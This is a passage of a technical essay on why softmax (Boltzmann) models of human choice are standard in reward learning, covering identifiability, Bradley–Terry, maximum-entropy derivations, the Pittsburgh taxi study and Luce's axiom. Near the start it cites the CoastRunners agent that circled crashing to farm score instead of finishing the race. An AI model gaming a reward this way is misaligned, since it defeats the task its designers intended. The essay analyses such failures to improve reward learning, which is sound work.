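# Why softmax (Boltzmann) models of human choice remain the default in reward learning

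## The softmax choice model and three kinds of reason for using it

Reward learning is the inference of a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, from human behaviour or feedback. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, people specify that reward badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners because it found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. Reward learning replaces the handwritten reward function with an estimate of what people want.

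Most work on reward learning takes one of two forms. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes demonstrations of a task, such as a person driving, and infers the reward the person was pursuing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of outputs, often two answers by a language model to the same prompt, and ask which is better. The developers then fit a reward to these comparisons and train the model to score well on it. In both cases, the learner has to infer a reward from people's choices.

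### Why behaviour alone fixes no reward

Suppose a woman walks home through the park every evening when she could take the main road. Three explanations fit her behavior. The most natural is that she likes the park, but she may also dislike it and tend to choose what she likes least, or have no preference and walk that way out of habit. Watching her for more evenings will not show which is right.

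Armstrong and Mindermann proved this formally. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So behaviour doesn't constrain the reward without restrictions on the planner.

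Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify a person's reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimizes it. This part of the argument is semi-formal, since it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. They conclude that the learner needs an assumption about how people choose that no amount of observation can supply. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that inferring a reward requires assuming something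 about how the person plans.

This is a good argument for having some choice model. It gives no support to any particular one.

### The formula

The softmax choice model, which many authors call Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational, gives each option c in a choice set C the probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is the reward of the option, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how sharply choice favours higher reward. The sum in the denominator, the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. The choice set contains the options the learner assumes the person chose from. The person may see these options, as when comparing two answers, or they may be implicit, as when someone demonstrates a drive and so in effect chooses it over every other drive she could have made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from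 Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) puts almost every type of feedback in this form, following *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). Pressing a robot's emergency stop, for instance, becomes a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on.

The walker now has three routes home, with rewards of 1 for the park, 0.8 for the main road and 0 for the ring road. At β = 5 the exponentials are exp(5) = 148.4, exp(4) = 54.6 and exp(0) = 1. They sum to 204.0, so the probability that she takes the park is 148.4/204.0, or 72.7%.

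| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park | 1 | 33.3% | 45.7% | 72.7% |
| Main road | 0.8 | 33.3% | 37.4% | 26.8% |
| Ring road | 0 | 33.3% | 16.8% | 0.5% |

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that she takes the park approaches 1. In between, the worse a route is, the less often she takes it. At β = 5 she almost never takes the ring road, but she still takes the slightly worse main road on more than a quarter of evenings.

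Now close the ring road. With two options a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(a)) leaves

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). The probability is a logistic function of the reward difference, and at β = 5 the park now gets 73.1%. The odds of park against main road stay at about 2.7 to 1 whether or not the ring road is open, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that fitting a reward under this model in RLHF amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

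The reward and β enter the formula only as a product, so choices can reveal only the product. For example, rewards of 5, 4 and 0 with β = 1 give exactly the last column of the table. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that nobody can estimate β separately without calibration data, meaning choices among options whose rewards are already known. The usual practice of setting β to 1 therefore only fixes the units of reward and doesn't measure how rational people are. But it causes errors when people differ in β. If two walkers both have the rewards in the table, but one has β = 5 and the other β = 1, a learner that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that the first cares five times as much about her route.

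The sign of β matters more than its size. Negating both β and every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model rules out the perverse walker who seeks the worst route only by assuming that β is not negative, and Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption cannot be established from observation.

### Whole routes, single turns and artificial agents

A walk home is a series of turns, and one can apply the formula to the whole route or to each turn. Softmax over trajectories treats each complete route as an option and scores it by its total reward. Softmax over actions treats each turn as an option and scores it by Q*, the total reward the walker can expect if she makes that turn and then acts optimally.

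Softmax over trajectories and softmax over Q* can make very different predictions. Suppose that at the first fork a left turn leads to a single route home, a right turn leads to a junction with three routes, and all four routes have a reward of 1. Softmax over trajectories gives each route a probability of a quarter, so she turns left 25% of the time. Under softmax over Q*, the two turns have equal value, so she turns left 50% of the time. The trajectory version thus predicts that people drift towards parts of the map with more routes through them, whatever β is. When outcomes depend partly on chance, it also makes lucky outcomes more probable, as if the person could choose her luck. A third version, causal entropy maximisation, also works turn by turn but values each turn assuming that later turns will be noisy too. In the example it agrees with the trajectory version, because the noise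 at the second junction counts as a kind of bonus. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation as the three most common models in IRL, so a paper that says only that it assumes softmax choice hasn't specified which version it uses.

The same formula is also used to choose actions for artificial agents. An engineer may have a system pick actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q) so that it keeps exploring, or because training then goes more smoothly. This is a design decision and makes no claim about people. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the rule from axioms that build on R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work. Pitis notes that Luce was trying to model human choice, whereas the paper uses the axioms to say what an agent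 should do. The derivation is therefore not evidence that people choose this way.

### What the model claims about people

As a description of people the softmax choice model makes four claims that observation could refute.

In the softmax model, the probability of an error depends only on the gap in reward between the options. This is partly plausible. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, credits the model with capturing the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, because the comparison is harder. But a comparison can be hard for other reasons. Two long mathematical proofs, one of them with a subtle flaw, may differ greatly in worth and still be difficult to tell apart. The model can represent that difficulty only by shrinking the reward gap between them.

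Under the softmax model, errors are independent from one choice to the next. Suppose the walker takes the main road ten evenings in a row out of habit, although on reflection she would still rate the park 0.2 higher. With two routes and β = 5, the model gives one such evening a probability of 26.9% and ten in a row a probability of about two in a million. A learner that uses the model will infer that she prefers the main road. Armstrong and Mindermann note more generally that repeated suboptimal actions lead to wrong inferences. The same problem can arise in RLHF, where an annotator who overrates long answers will do so in comparison after comparison.

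The model also assumes that people evaluate the options correctly and that noise then affects their choice. For any positive β, the better of two options gets more than half the probability, so the model cannot produce a consistent majority for the worse one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe a well-known case of such a majority. Told that Linda was a philosophy student concerned with discrimination and social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. If the correct answer has the higher reward, no positive β reproduces that result. The assumption is even stronger in sequential tasks, where evaluating an action correctly means accounting for everything that follows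 from it. Kim and colleagues object that human foresight is short and varies with the situation, for instance under time pressure. The model also doesn't cover someone who is still learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats softmax choice as a model of failure to optimise, not of learning, and has to assume separately that the person's estimate of her own reward converges on the truth.

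The last claim is that a single β applies to all choices. Horter and colleagues observe that standard practice holds β fixed across annotators and comparisons, which amounts to assuming that everyone is equally reliable all the time. Kaufmann and colleagues mention fatigue and boredom among the reasons to doubt this. The claim about gaps depends on this one. A gap of 0.2 judged at β = 5 and a gap of 1 judged at β = 1 both produce 73% agreement, so if β varies between comparisons, the error rate no longer measures the gap.

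*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the assumptions that preferences are transitive and that a single number represents them. Both are assumptions about the reward function, and every choice model that gives each outcome one score shares them.

### Still the default

The people who use the model know most of this. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of IRL are well known to be false in most applications. Even so, Freedman reports that researchers most often model human feedback with softmax, and that it is now the dominant model for the safety fine-tuning of language models. Horter and colleagues call it the standard model of human decision-making. Pitis calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, though that description covers artificial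 agents as well as people. Kim and colleagues describe standard IRL, which learns from demonstrations, as assuming that people sum reward over all future steps and choose with probability proportional to the exponential of that sum.

Horter and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both propose replacements for the softmax model, which gives them some reason to call it standard. General treatments of the field have less reason to exaggerate, and they agree. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for training reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard architecture in the same terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the usual RLHF model with the binary logit, which is widely used in economics, and finds the same reward difference in direct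 preference optimisation, a method that has no separate reward model. These are informed judgements rather than counts of methods in use, but they don't substantially disagree.

### Descriptive, inferential and computational reasons

People give quite different reasons for using the softmax model as the default despite its doubtful claims, depending on what they need the model to do.

A descriptive reason is a reason to believe that people choose as the model predicts. It needs evidence from human choices that favours this model over similar ones. Freedman's remark about close options is a descriptive reason, but it lacks such evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general family of link functions, the curves that turn a reward difference into a choice probability. Any strictly increasing curve with the right symmetry makes errors more frequent when the options are close, and the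 logistic curve is one of many. Freedman's observation is therefore evidence against perfect choice and pure randomness, but it does not establish the exponential form.

An inferential reason is a reason to expect a good learned reward or policy (a complete rule for acting in every situation) even if the model is false of people. For example, if the walker's true β is 5 and the learner assumes 1, the learned rewards come out five times too large, but the ranking of routes doesn't change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, for softmax over Q*, the learned reward still puts all policies in the right order when β is wrong. The same theorem shows that this guarantee extends to no other error in the model. An inferential reason therefore has to show that the errors people really make do limited damage to what is being learned, and whether they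 do depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can accept a reward that misstates the demonstrator's intentions if it helps the imitation, but a designer who wants to find out what the demonstrator values cannot.

Computational reasons concern how easy the model is to fit, sample or optimise. The formula and its gradient both have closed forms, so a program can adjust the reward step by step to fit the data. A computational reason is convincing only if the alternatives are harder to use at the scale in question, and even then it doesn't establish that the learned reward is any good. *From Approximation to Emergence* comes close to relying on computational reasons alone. It presents the Bradley–Terry model as deliberately minimal and denies that the model takes human values to be literally scalar or logistic. This position gives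 up the descriptive reason, and someone who holds it still needs an inferential one.

Authors seldom separate the three kinds of reason. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the model's popularity in a single paragraph that cites its closed form (which they find particularly compelling), Luce's choice axiom, and the principle of maximum entropy. The closed form is a computational reason. Luce's axiom is a descriptive reason only if people obey it, and Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that they do. The maximum-entropy argument is harder to classify because it combines a premise about how well people choose with a rule about what to assume when one knows nothing more.

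## The maximum-entropy derivation

The maximum-entropy argument derives the exponential in the softmax choice model from a general rule for reasoning with incomplete information. Reward learning has two versions of this argument. The 2008 version starts from averages that researchers measure in demonstrations, while the 2020 version starts from an assumption about how far people fall short of their best option. Both lead to the same formula, but they give quite different reasons to trust a reward learned with it.

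### Jaynes's principle and the exponential form

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. Suppose a modeller knows something about a probability distribution, such as the average of some quantity, but not enough to pin the distribution down. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the modeller adopts the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what is known. The entropy

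H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. Jaynes's thought was that any other distribution would lean towards some options for no reason the modeller could give. He called the resulting estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

Now suppose the modeller knows that some quantity f(c) has average m. The task is to maximise H(P) while keeping the average at m and making the probabilities add to one. The usual method gives each condition a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on violating it:

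L = −Σ P(c) log P(c) + λ (Σ P(c) − 1) + β (Σ P(c) f(c) − m).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(c) is zero:

−log P(c) − 1 + λ + β f(c) = 0, so P(c) = exp(λ − 1) · exp(β f(c)).

The factor exp(λ − 1) only makes the probabilities add to one, so it equals one over the partition function. The other multiplier, β, takes whatever value produces the average m. Entropy is concave in the probabilities, so this solution is the maximum. If f is the reward, the result is the softmax choice model. If the modeller knows several averages, each gets its own multiplier, and the exponent becomes a weighted sum.

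The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy together with a constraint on an average. If the modeller measures uncertainty differently, or knows something other than an average, the formula generally changes.

### Matching a demonstrator's average features

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) brought the principle into IRL to resolve an ambiguity. It describes each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of them. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner can do as well as a demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's average features. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) spells out the one-line proof. Average reward is the same weighted sum of the average features, so a learner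 that matches the demonstrator's average features also matches their average reward, whatever the weights are.

However, many behaviours have the same average features. Suppose the walker's routes differ only in minutes of greenery, with 10 for the park, 5 for the main road and 0 for the ring road. If she averages 7 minutes an evening, all of the following distributions over routes fit.

| Park | Main road | Ring road | Average green minutes | Entropy |
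| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 7 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 7 | 0.61 |
| 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 7 | 0.97 |

The weights are also ambiguous, since a weight of zero makes every route equally good and any behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the earlier work offered no way to choose. The maximum-entropy principle selects the last row, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.128 per green minute.

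In this version, the calculation takes average features as input, not a reward, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that make the model match those averages. Interpreting the weights as the walker's preferences is a further step, because the derivation doesn't require her to want anything. One could compute "reward weights" in the same way for a leaf blowing across the park, from the places where it tends to go.

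Without that step, Ziebart and colleagues can still guarantee that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever weights she is really trying to optimise. This is a good inferential reason because it doesn't depend on the softmax model being true of her. It also requires no extra work, since the maximum-entropy distribution is the same one a researcher gets by fitting a softmax model with linear rewards by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the weights that make the observed routes most probable. The reason, as Shalizi (2006) explains in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, is that within an exponential family, the maximum-likelihood fit is the one whose averages match the observed averages. So fitting the softmax model to whole routes in this way reproduces the demonstrator's average features even if she chooses in a completely different way.

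However, every row of the table has the same average green minutes and so earns the same reward as the walker. The guarantee therefore holds without maximum entropy, which only selects among behaviours that are already equally good by this standard.

The guarantee also applies only to the learner's behaviour, not to the learned reward. Suppose the walker dislikes greenery, at −1 per minute, but goes through the park out of habit. A learner that copies her with the probabilities in the last row scores −7 on average, as she does, but its learned weight is positive. A robot that maximises reward using this weight will go through the park every evening and score −10. Many people who learn a reward intend to optimise it later, perhaps in a new place, and the guarantee does not cover that use.

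In practice, the features must also include everything the demonstrator cares about. If the walker values street lamps and nobody recorded them, matching her green minutes does not guarantee that the model will match how many lamps she passes. The researcher also has only a sample of her routes, so the averages contain some error. Ziebart and colleagues note that this error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so the list of features can be long. Gleave and Toyer show that the maximum-likelihood form allows non-linear rewards, including neural networks. But a neural network that learns its own features has no fixed list to match, so the one-line proof no longer applies.

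### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments and described each path by 22 counts of road type, speed, lanes and turns. They discarded roughly 30% of the approximately 13,000 recorded trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 for testing. Each model predicted a trip's path from its start and destination.

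The main competitors were softmax over actions, which applies the exponential to Q* at each junction, and maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated paths score higher than all others by a clear margin. Maximum margin planning has trouble when people behave imperfectly, because there may be no such reward. The researchers also included a simple baseline that predicts the fastest route.

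| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, cheapest path under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Softmax over paths (maximum entropy) | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

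Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's improvements are statistically significant, but the study is narrower evidence about people than it looks. The two matching columns score a model on one predicted path. Under softmax over paths, the most probable path is the one with the highest reward, and this would still be true if any other increasing curve replaced the exponential. The 78.79% is therefore much more a test of the learned road costs than of the shape of the noise.

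The log probability does depend on the noise. Assuming natural logarithms, the gap of 1.06 means that softmax over paths gave a typical trip about 2.9 times as much probability as softmax over actions did. But both models use the exponential and differ only in where they apply it, so the comparison is not evidence for the exponential over another curve. According to the paper's text, this score is for the training paths, but according to the caption of its results, it is for withheld paths. The researchers also trained the path model over a reduced class of "reasonably good paths". If the action model had to spread its probability over a larger class, that accounts for some of the gap.

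For these drivers and these features, softmax over whole paths predicted better than softmax over single turns. This modest finding describes the drivers as a group, since the researchers fitted one set of costs to all 25.

### The worst case for a forecaster

Maximum entropy has a worst-case guarantee from the theory of forecasting. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game in which a forecaster announces a probability q(c) for every option c. Nature then reveals which option occurs, and the forecaster incurs a log loss of −log q(c). The forecaster knows some averages, but nature may use any distribution that fits them. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast that minimises the worst expected loss.

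The walker example shows why. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, the loss is 0.59 if she takes the park, 1.23 for the main road and 1.87 for the ring road. Each five-minute drop in green time adds 0.64 to the loss. The expected loss therefore depends only on her average green minutes, which the forecaster knows to be 7, and it is 0.97 for every distribution in the earlier table. Every other forecast has a higher worst-case expected loss, because its expected loss is above 0.97 if her true distribution is the maximum-entropy one. The forecast of 70% park and 30% ring road has an infinite loss if she takes the main road.

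Gleave and Toyer cite the same game as a formal justification for using the principle in maximum causal entropy IRL, a later method by Ziebart. In 2022 they described this method as the most popular formulation of IRL. It corrects a flaw in softmax over trajectories, which tends to treat luck as something the person can choose. Suppose the walker can go on foot or take a bus that arrives at one of eight equally likely times, and all nine outcomes have the same reward. Maximising the entropy of complete trajectories gives the bus a probability of eight ninths, because it counts the randomness in the arrival time, which she doesn't control. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in her own choices, given what she can see when she makes them, so the bus gets a probability of one half. The 2008 method handles chance with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on how people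 behave.

The log-loss guarantee is another inferential reason for using softmax. It doesn't require believing that people choose by softmax, only that the averages are right. But it only covers forecasts of behaviour. In the example of the walker who dislikes greenery, the inferred weight has the wrong sign, yet the forecaster's worst-case loss is still 0.97.

The exponential form also depends on the penalty. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own entropy, and that maximising this entropy gives the safest decision for that loss. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. With an average of 7 green minutes, the safest forecast is then 53.3%, 33.3% and 13.3%. These probabilities fall in equal steps rather than equal ratios, so they are no longer exponential. Log loss clearly suits data compression and some kinds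 of gambling, and it is natural for anyone who scores models by likelihood. It is less clear that it suits a robot deciding how to help someone. Grünwald and Dawid decline to advocate the maximum-entropy principle, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems.

Defenders of the maximum-entropy principle have tried to show that certain consistency requirements single out Shannon's entropy. One such requirement is that when two systems are independent, it shouldn't matter whether the modeller treats them separately or together. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argues that this requirement does not single out Shannon's entropy. Even if the defenders were right, their result would concern how a modeller should reason and would not be evidence about how people choose.

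### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues ask directly why softmax is a reasonable model of human choice, and their answer brings in a psychological premise. Herbert Simon had proposed that people, whose time and abilities are limited, don't look for the best option. They "satisfice", which means that they take an option that clears some threshold of acceptability. Jeon and colleagues represent this as a person whose expected reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε:

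Σ P(c) r(c) = max r(c) − ε.

They then maximise entropy subject to this constraint. The derivation above applies with f equal to the reward and gives the softmax choice model, in which β falls as ε rises. The person's choices approach perfection as ε approaches zero, and β is zero when ε equals the shortfall of a random chooser. They conclude that softmax models a satisficing person without any other assumption about how she chooses.

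The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion leaves out that β depends on the set of options, even when ε is fixed. Let ε be 0.2. If the person has two options with rewards 1 and 0, she must take the better one 80% of the time. She is then 4 times as likely to take it as the other, so β = ln 4, or about 1.39. If she has four options with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, she must still take the best one 80% of the time, but she takes each of the others only 6.7% of the time. The best option is now 12 times as likely as each of the others, so β = ln 12, or about 2.48.

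Fixing β, as researchers usually do, is therefore different from fixing ε. As bad options are added, a person with a constant ε keeps the same expected shortfall, while a person with a constant β does worse. At β = ln 4, her shortfall rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and she takes the best of the four options only 57% of the time. An experiment could distinguish these two patterns, but the derivation gives no reason to expect a constant β.

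For the comparisons used in RLHF, a constant ε gives absurd results. With two options, the expected shortfall is the error rate multiplied by the gap in reward. If ε is 0.2, the error rate is 20% when the gap is 1 and 50% when the gap is 0.4. When the gap is 0.3, the person has to choose the worse option two times in three, which makes β negative. If the constraint is instead a shortfall of at most 0.2, maximum entropy makes the person choose at random between the two options whenever the gap is below 0.4. To recover the usual Bradley–Terry model, ε has to vary between pairs exactly as a constant β implies. The constant β is therefore an additional assumption, and a learner relies on it when comparing evidence from different pairs.

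The derivation also changes what satisficing means. Suppose the three routes have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the walker accepts anything above 0.8. If she picks evenly among acceptable routes, her probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0%, and her expected reward is 0.95. The softmax model with the same expected reward has a β of about 4.05 and gives probabilities of 59%, 40% and 1%. It therefore predicts that she favors the best route, although by Simon's account she has stopped comparing. It also predicts that she sometimes takes a route she would reject.

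Taken literally, Simon's premise is that the chosen option clears the threshold every time. The maximum-entropy distribution under this condition is an even split among the acceptable options, not softmax. The exponential appears only when the modeller replaces this condition with the assumption that choices fall short by ε on average. That assumption may be reasonable, but it affects the learned reward. The walker prefers the park to the main road but finds both acceptable, so a learner that fits softmax to the even split will wrongly infer that she values them equally.

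### Why constrain an average?

To draw conclusions about people's rewards from the maximum-entropy principle, a researcher needs three premises that the mathematics doesn't establish. The relevant information must take the form of an average, there must be a right way to count options, and the researcher's uncertainty about the person's choices must match the randomness in those choices.

The first premise has received the most criticism. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, observes that someone has to turn data into constraints on probabilities, usually by setting the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Other rules lead to very different probabilities, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory. Shalizi calls the usual rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory".

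One difficulty is that a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the average. If the walker took the park on seven evenings out of ten, the probability of taking it may not be 70%. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all probabilities as equally plausible, gives 8/12, or 66.7%. A commenter on *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a forum post that defends the principle, raises this objection. Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, say that Jaynes advocated ignoring the uncertainty and treating the observed average as exact. Manfred Jaeger's *Constraints as Data* (2001) traces the practice to an assumption that constraints are knowledge, and argues that treating them as data leads to a completely different kind of inference. The problem is serious for a household robot that has watched three demonstrations,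 but minor for a study with thousands of trips.

Shalizi's main complaint is more damaging, because more data don't help. In physics, where the method began, a researcher can measure the temperature of a gas but can't inspect every molecule, and so has only averages to work with. Someone studying choices can observe the choices themselves. Suppose that over many evenings the walker takes the park 70% of the time, the ring road 30% of the time and the main road never. Her average is 7 green minutes, and from that the maximum-entropy model predicts that she takes the main road on 29% of evenings. The researcher's records plainly contradict this, but the method discards them. If the researcher instead constrains the frequency of every route, the method returns the observed frequencies and the researcher learns nothing. The useful models lie between these extremes, and choosing one means assuming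 that certain averages contain everything relevant in the data.

Jaynes answered complaints of this kind by saying that maximum-entropy estimates are the best anyone could make from the information used, whether or not they agree with experiment. A bad forecast of the main road would then show that the modeller left something out and should add it, for example as a feature that marks the main road. This is sensible advice about building models, but on this view the principle itself can't be wrong about the walker, so it can't be evidence about her.

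Researchers also dispute whether maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Grünwald and Dawid list incompatibility with Bayesian updating among the principle's problems, while Uffink argues that the answer depends on the constraint rule. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) argues that maximum entropy is a special case of Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours high-entropy distributions. If so, the principle is compatible with Bayesian updating, but the prior needs to be defended. Applied to human choice, the prior amounts to an empirical claim that people's behaviour is about as spread out as the known averages permit, and people with strong habits are counterexamples.

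The satisficing version constrains the person's average reward, which nobody has measured in reward learning because the reward is what the learner is trying to find. The constraint is therefore a hypothesis about the person and can't count as information in Jaynes's sense. The feature-matching version avoids this problem because Ziebart and colleagues constrain feature averages that they measured.

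### What counts as one option?

If modellers know nothing except the list of options, the maximum-entropy principle gives every option the same probability, so the result depends on how they list the options. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this, though for a different purpose, with a fork much like the walker's. One branch is route 3, the other leads to a second junction where routes 1 and 2 separate, and all three routes have the same reward. Softmax over paths gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over actions gives route 3 a half and the others a quarter each, and it gives different probabilities again on the return trip.

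Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect because, in a model that splits probability at each junction, equally good routes can have different probabilities and the best route may not be the most probable. These objections are reasonable, but being noncommittal about paths gives the even split and being noncommittal about turns gives the uneven one, so the maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine which split is right. Which one is more plausible also depends on the routes. If routes 1 and 2 separate only to pass a fountain on different sides, it seems odd for the fountain to raise the share of people who go that way from a half to two thirds. Near-duplicates of this kind are also the standard problem for IIA.

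The derivation by Jeon and colleagues has the same gap, though it is harder to see. They define entropy relative to a base measure F, a weighting of the options that the modeller fixes in advance. Strictly, the solution is then P(c) proportional to F(c) exp(β r(c)), which reduces to the familiar formula only if F weights all options equally. Equal weighting may seem harmless for a short list of routes, but there is no neutral weighting for continuous options. If someone demonstrates a reach with her arm, weighting all elbow angles equally gives a different probability for the same movement and reward than weighting all hand positions equally.

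Shalizi describes a setting in which counting options equally would be right. Someone draws a very large sample at random, with every option equally likely, and discards it unless its average equals the required value. Almost all the samples kept will look like the maximum-entropy distribution, so in this setting the method is a shortcut for an exact calculation. For the taxi drivers, that calculation would start by assuming that they are equally likely to choose any path in Pittsburgh, however roundabout. The researchers evidently didn't believe that, since they limited the model to reasonably good paths before fitting it. This restriction sped up the computation and excluded cycles, but it was also a judgement about F.

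### The modeller's ignorance and the person's randomness

Jaynes's probabilities describe what a modeller knows. In a recent defence, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, Williamson (2024) similarly argues that choosing the distribution of greatest entropy commits the modeller to as little as possible on matters the evidence leaves open. Reward learning often uses the same distribution to describe randomness in the demonstrator's choices instead. Gleave and Toyer write that maximum causal entropy IRL models the demonstrator as maximising her return plus a bonus for randomising, and that the bonus allows the algorithm to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

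Jaynes himself objected to this move in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), calling it the mind projection fallacy. One form of the fallacy is to infer from "my own ignorance" that "nature is indeterminate". He points out that one could write a hundred different deterministic computer programs that produce random-looking data. He had quantum physics and conventional statistics in mind, but the argument also applies to a walk home. The walker may take the main road whenever rain is forecast. A modeller who doesn't have the forecasts should be uncertain about her route, but that uncertainty is no reason to conclude that she errs. Ziebart and colleagues give similar cases among their plans for future work, such as a driver who avoids a road only in rush hour or a steep hill only in winter. Their 2008 model has no features for time of day or weather, so it treats such a driver as noisy.

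A Jaynesian can reply that the learner doesn't have to assume the person chooses randomly. To infer a reward from a choice, it needs only its own probability for that choice under each possible reward, and maximum entropy is a way of setting that probability when one knows little else. This is probably the most defensible reading of the derivation, and it lets the learner use softmax without making any claim about what goes on in the walker's mind. The drawback is that β then measures how well the modeller's features account for what she does, rather than how rational she is. It should rise when someone adds the weather forecast to the data, even though she hasn't changed.

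The reading also undermines the assumption that errors are independent from one choice to the next, because whatever the modeller doesn't know about Monday's choice is often still true on Tuesday. The walker's ten evenings in a row on the main road were very improbable under independent errors. But if the 26.9% for a single evening represents the modeller's suspicion that she has a fixed habit of taking the main road, then all ten together also have a probability of 26.9%, because the first evening determines the rest. Maximising the entropy of the whole ten-evening sequence still makes the evenings independent unless a constraint links them, so a modeller who knows that people have habits has to add that knowledge as a constraint.

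To use the exponential formula as a description of the walker herself, we need an assumption about how she chooses. For example, we could assume that her choices obey certain rules, or that noise with a particular distribution disturbs her judgement of each route.

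## Derivations from choice axioms, random noise and the cost of deliberation

Several derivations of the softmax choice model start from an assumption about how people choose, such as that their choices follow a consistency rule or that thinking takes effort. If the assumption is true, it is a reason to think softmax describes human choice.

### Luce's axiom

Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as a law of choice. Under IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If every option has some chance of being chosen, IIA implies that each option c has a positive weight v(c), and that a person chooses c with probability v(c) divided by the sum of the weights of all the options on offer.

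This is not yet the softmax choice model, because nothing so far connects the weights to reward. The exponential needs a second premise, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. Pitis sets out the step that follows, which Luce also used. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one option against another whose reward is lower by d. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, since the probability of b cancels. Therefore

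ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂).

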